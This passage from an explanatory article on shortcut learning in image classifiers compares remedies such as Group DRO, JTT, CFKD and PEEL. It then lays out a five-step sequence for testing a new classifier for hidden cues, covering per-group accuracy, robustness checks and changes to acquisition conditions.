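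*MiMu* (2025), which introduces a method for handling several shortcuts at once, reports that combining a strong and a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on the strong one. How shortcuts interact in networks is still an open question.

### Can any remedy remove a cue that nobody has named?

No method can guarantee less reliance on shortcuts from the training data alone, because a shortcut may fit those data as well as the intended rule does. Distinguishing the two requires additional information.

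| Remedy | What it needs | Could it act on an unidentified cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Cue labels | Not deliberately |
| RRR | A marked region | Only if the cue lies inside the region |
| JTT, *ShortcutProbe* | Pictures that the cue causes a model to misclassify | Yes, if there are enough of them |
| CFKD | A generator and a reliable teacher | Yes, if the generator changes the cue |
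| Large learning rate | Exceptions in the training data | Yes, but without any guarantee |

CFKD's teacher only has to recognise that the object has not changed, even if the cue is invisible. If an edit altered only a faint camera trace, an expert would rightly keep the original label, and retraining could weaken the trace's influence. Adversarial training similarly keeps the original label on images with worst-case pixel changes. But CFKD's generator is designed to avoid faint changes that people cannot interpret, so it will often miss hidden cues.

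Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), makes the guessing systematic. It proposes changes that should not affect the label, such as a new background, measures how much each one changes the model's output compared with a harmless edit, and retrains the model on the edits that matter. One version finds its candidates by comparing pictures the model gets wrong with those it gets right. PEEL beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars when it was given a library containing the right edits. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits.

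Mistakes in checking the edits can also make the model rely less on the core feature, because an edit that accidentally turns the object into another class may keep the old label. When the core feature is right 99% of the time, the linear model tolerates such errors in only about 4% of the edits if one shortcut that is right 95% of the time remains, and in up to 50% if no shortcut remains.

Almost all the accuracy gains in these studies involve cues that the researchers had planted or already knew about. Such cues are a fair test of whether a method can remove a cue without being told what it is, but most of them were visible and strong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the related criticism that such evaluations confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, but not that it uses meaningful features instead. The layer that Stojnić and colleagues added to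 encoders is a partial exception, because it also weakened the influence of traces it had not been trained to remove.

### A test sequence for a new classifier

Each of the following tests can reveal a problem that the earlier ones may miss:

1. Measure ordinary accuracy on held-back pictures. A good score rules out pure memorisation. It does not rule out shortcuts, as the 97.5% on Squares shows.
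2. Test pixel robustness with both common corruptions and a strong worst-case attack. Together they can rule out high sensitivity to the changes tested, including many faint patterns. They cannot rule out a background, a legible tag or a camera trace larger than the perturbation budget.
3. Measure accuracy separately for each combination of class and suspected cue. Equal scores in large groups make heavy reliance on that cue unlikely, but say nothing about unlabelled cues. Small groups are little use. If the true accuracy is 80%, ten pictures give a margin of error of about 25 points, and 250 give about 5.
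4. Swap the acquisition conditions. Photograph or scan the same objects with different devices, recompress the files, and reverse any link between device and class. Stable answers rule out a strong effect of those particular changes on the pictures tested. They cannot rule out an effect of equipment or settings that nobody varied.
5. Search for unknown cues. Cluster the heatmaps and the errors, look for small changes that flip the answer, and check whether file records predict the mistakes. Then change each candidate cue on its own to see whether it matters. This step can find a shortcut but can never prove that there are none. Alavi derives an upper limit on a model's error, but it covers only the kinds of edit the developer has tried.

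After correcting a shortcut, the developer has to repeat the whole sequence, because the correction may have strengthened another. The final check should use new pictures from where the classifier will be used, collected after all the adjustments. They will show how much harm any remaining shortcut does under current conditions, even if nobody can identify it, but not how the classifier will perform after the hospital buys a new scanner.
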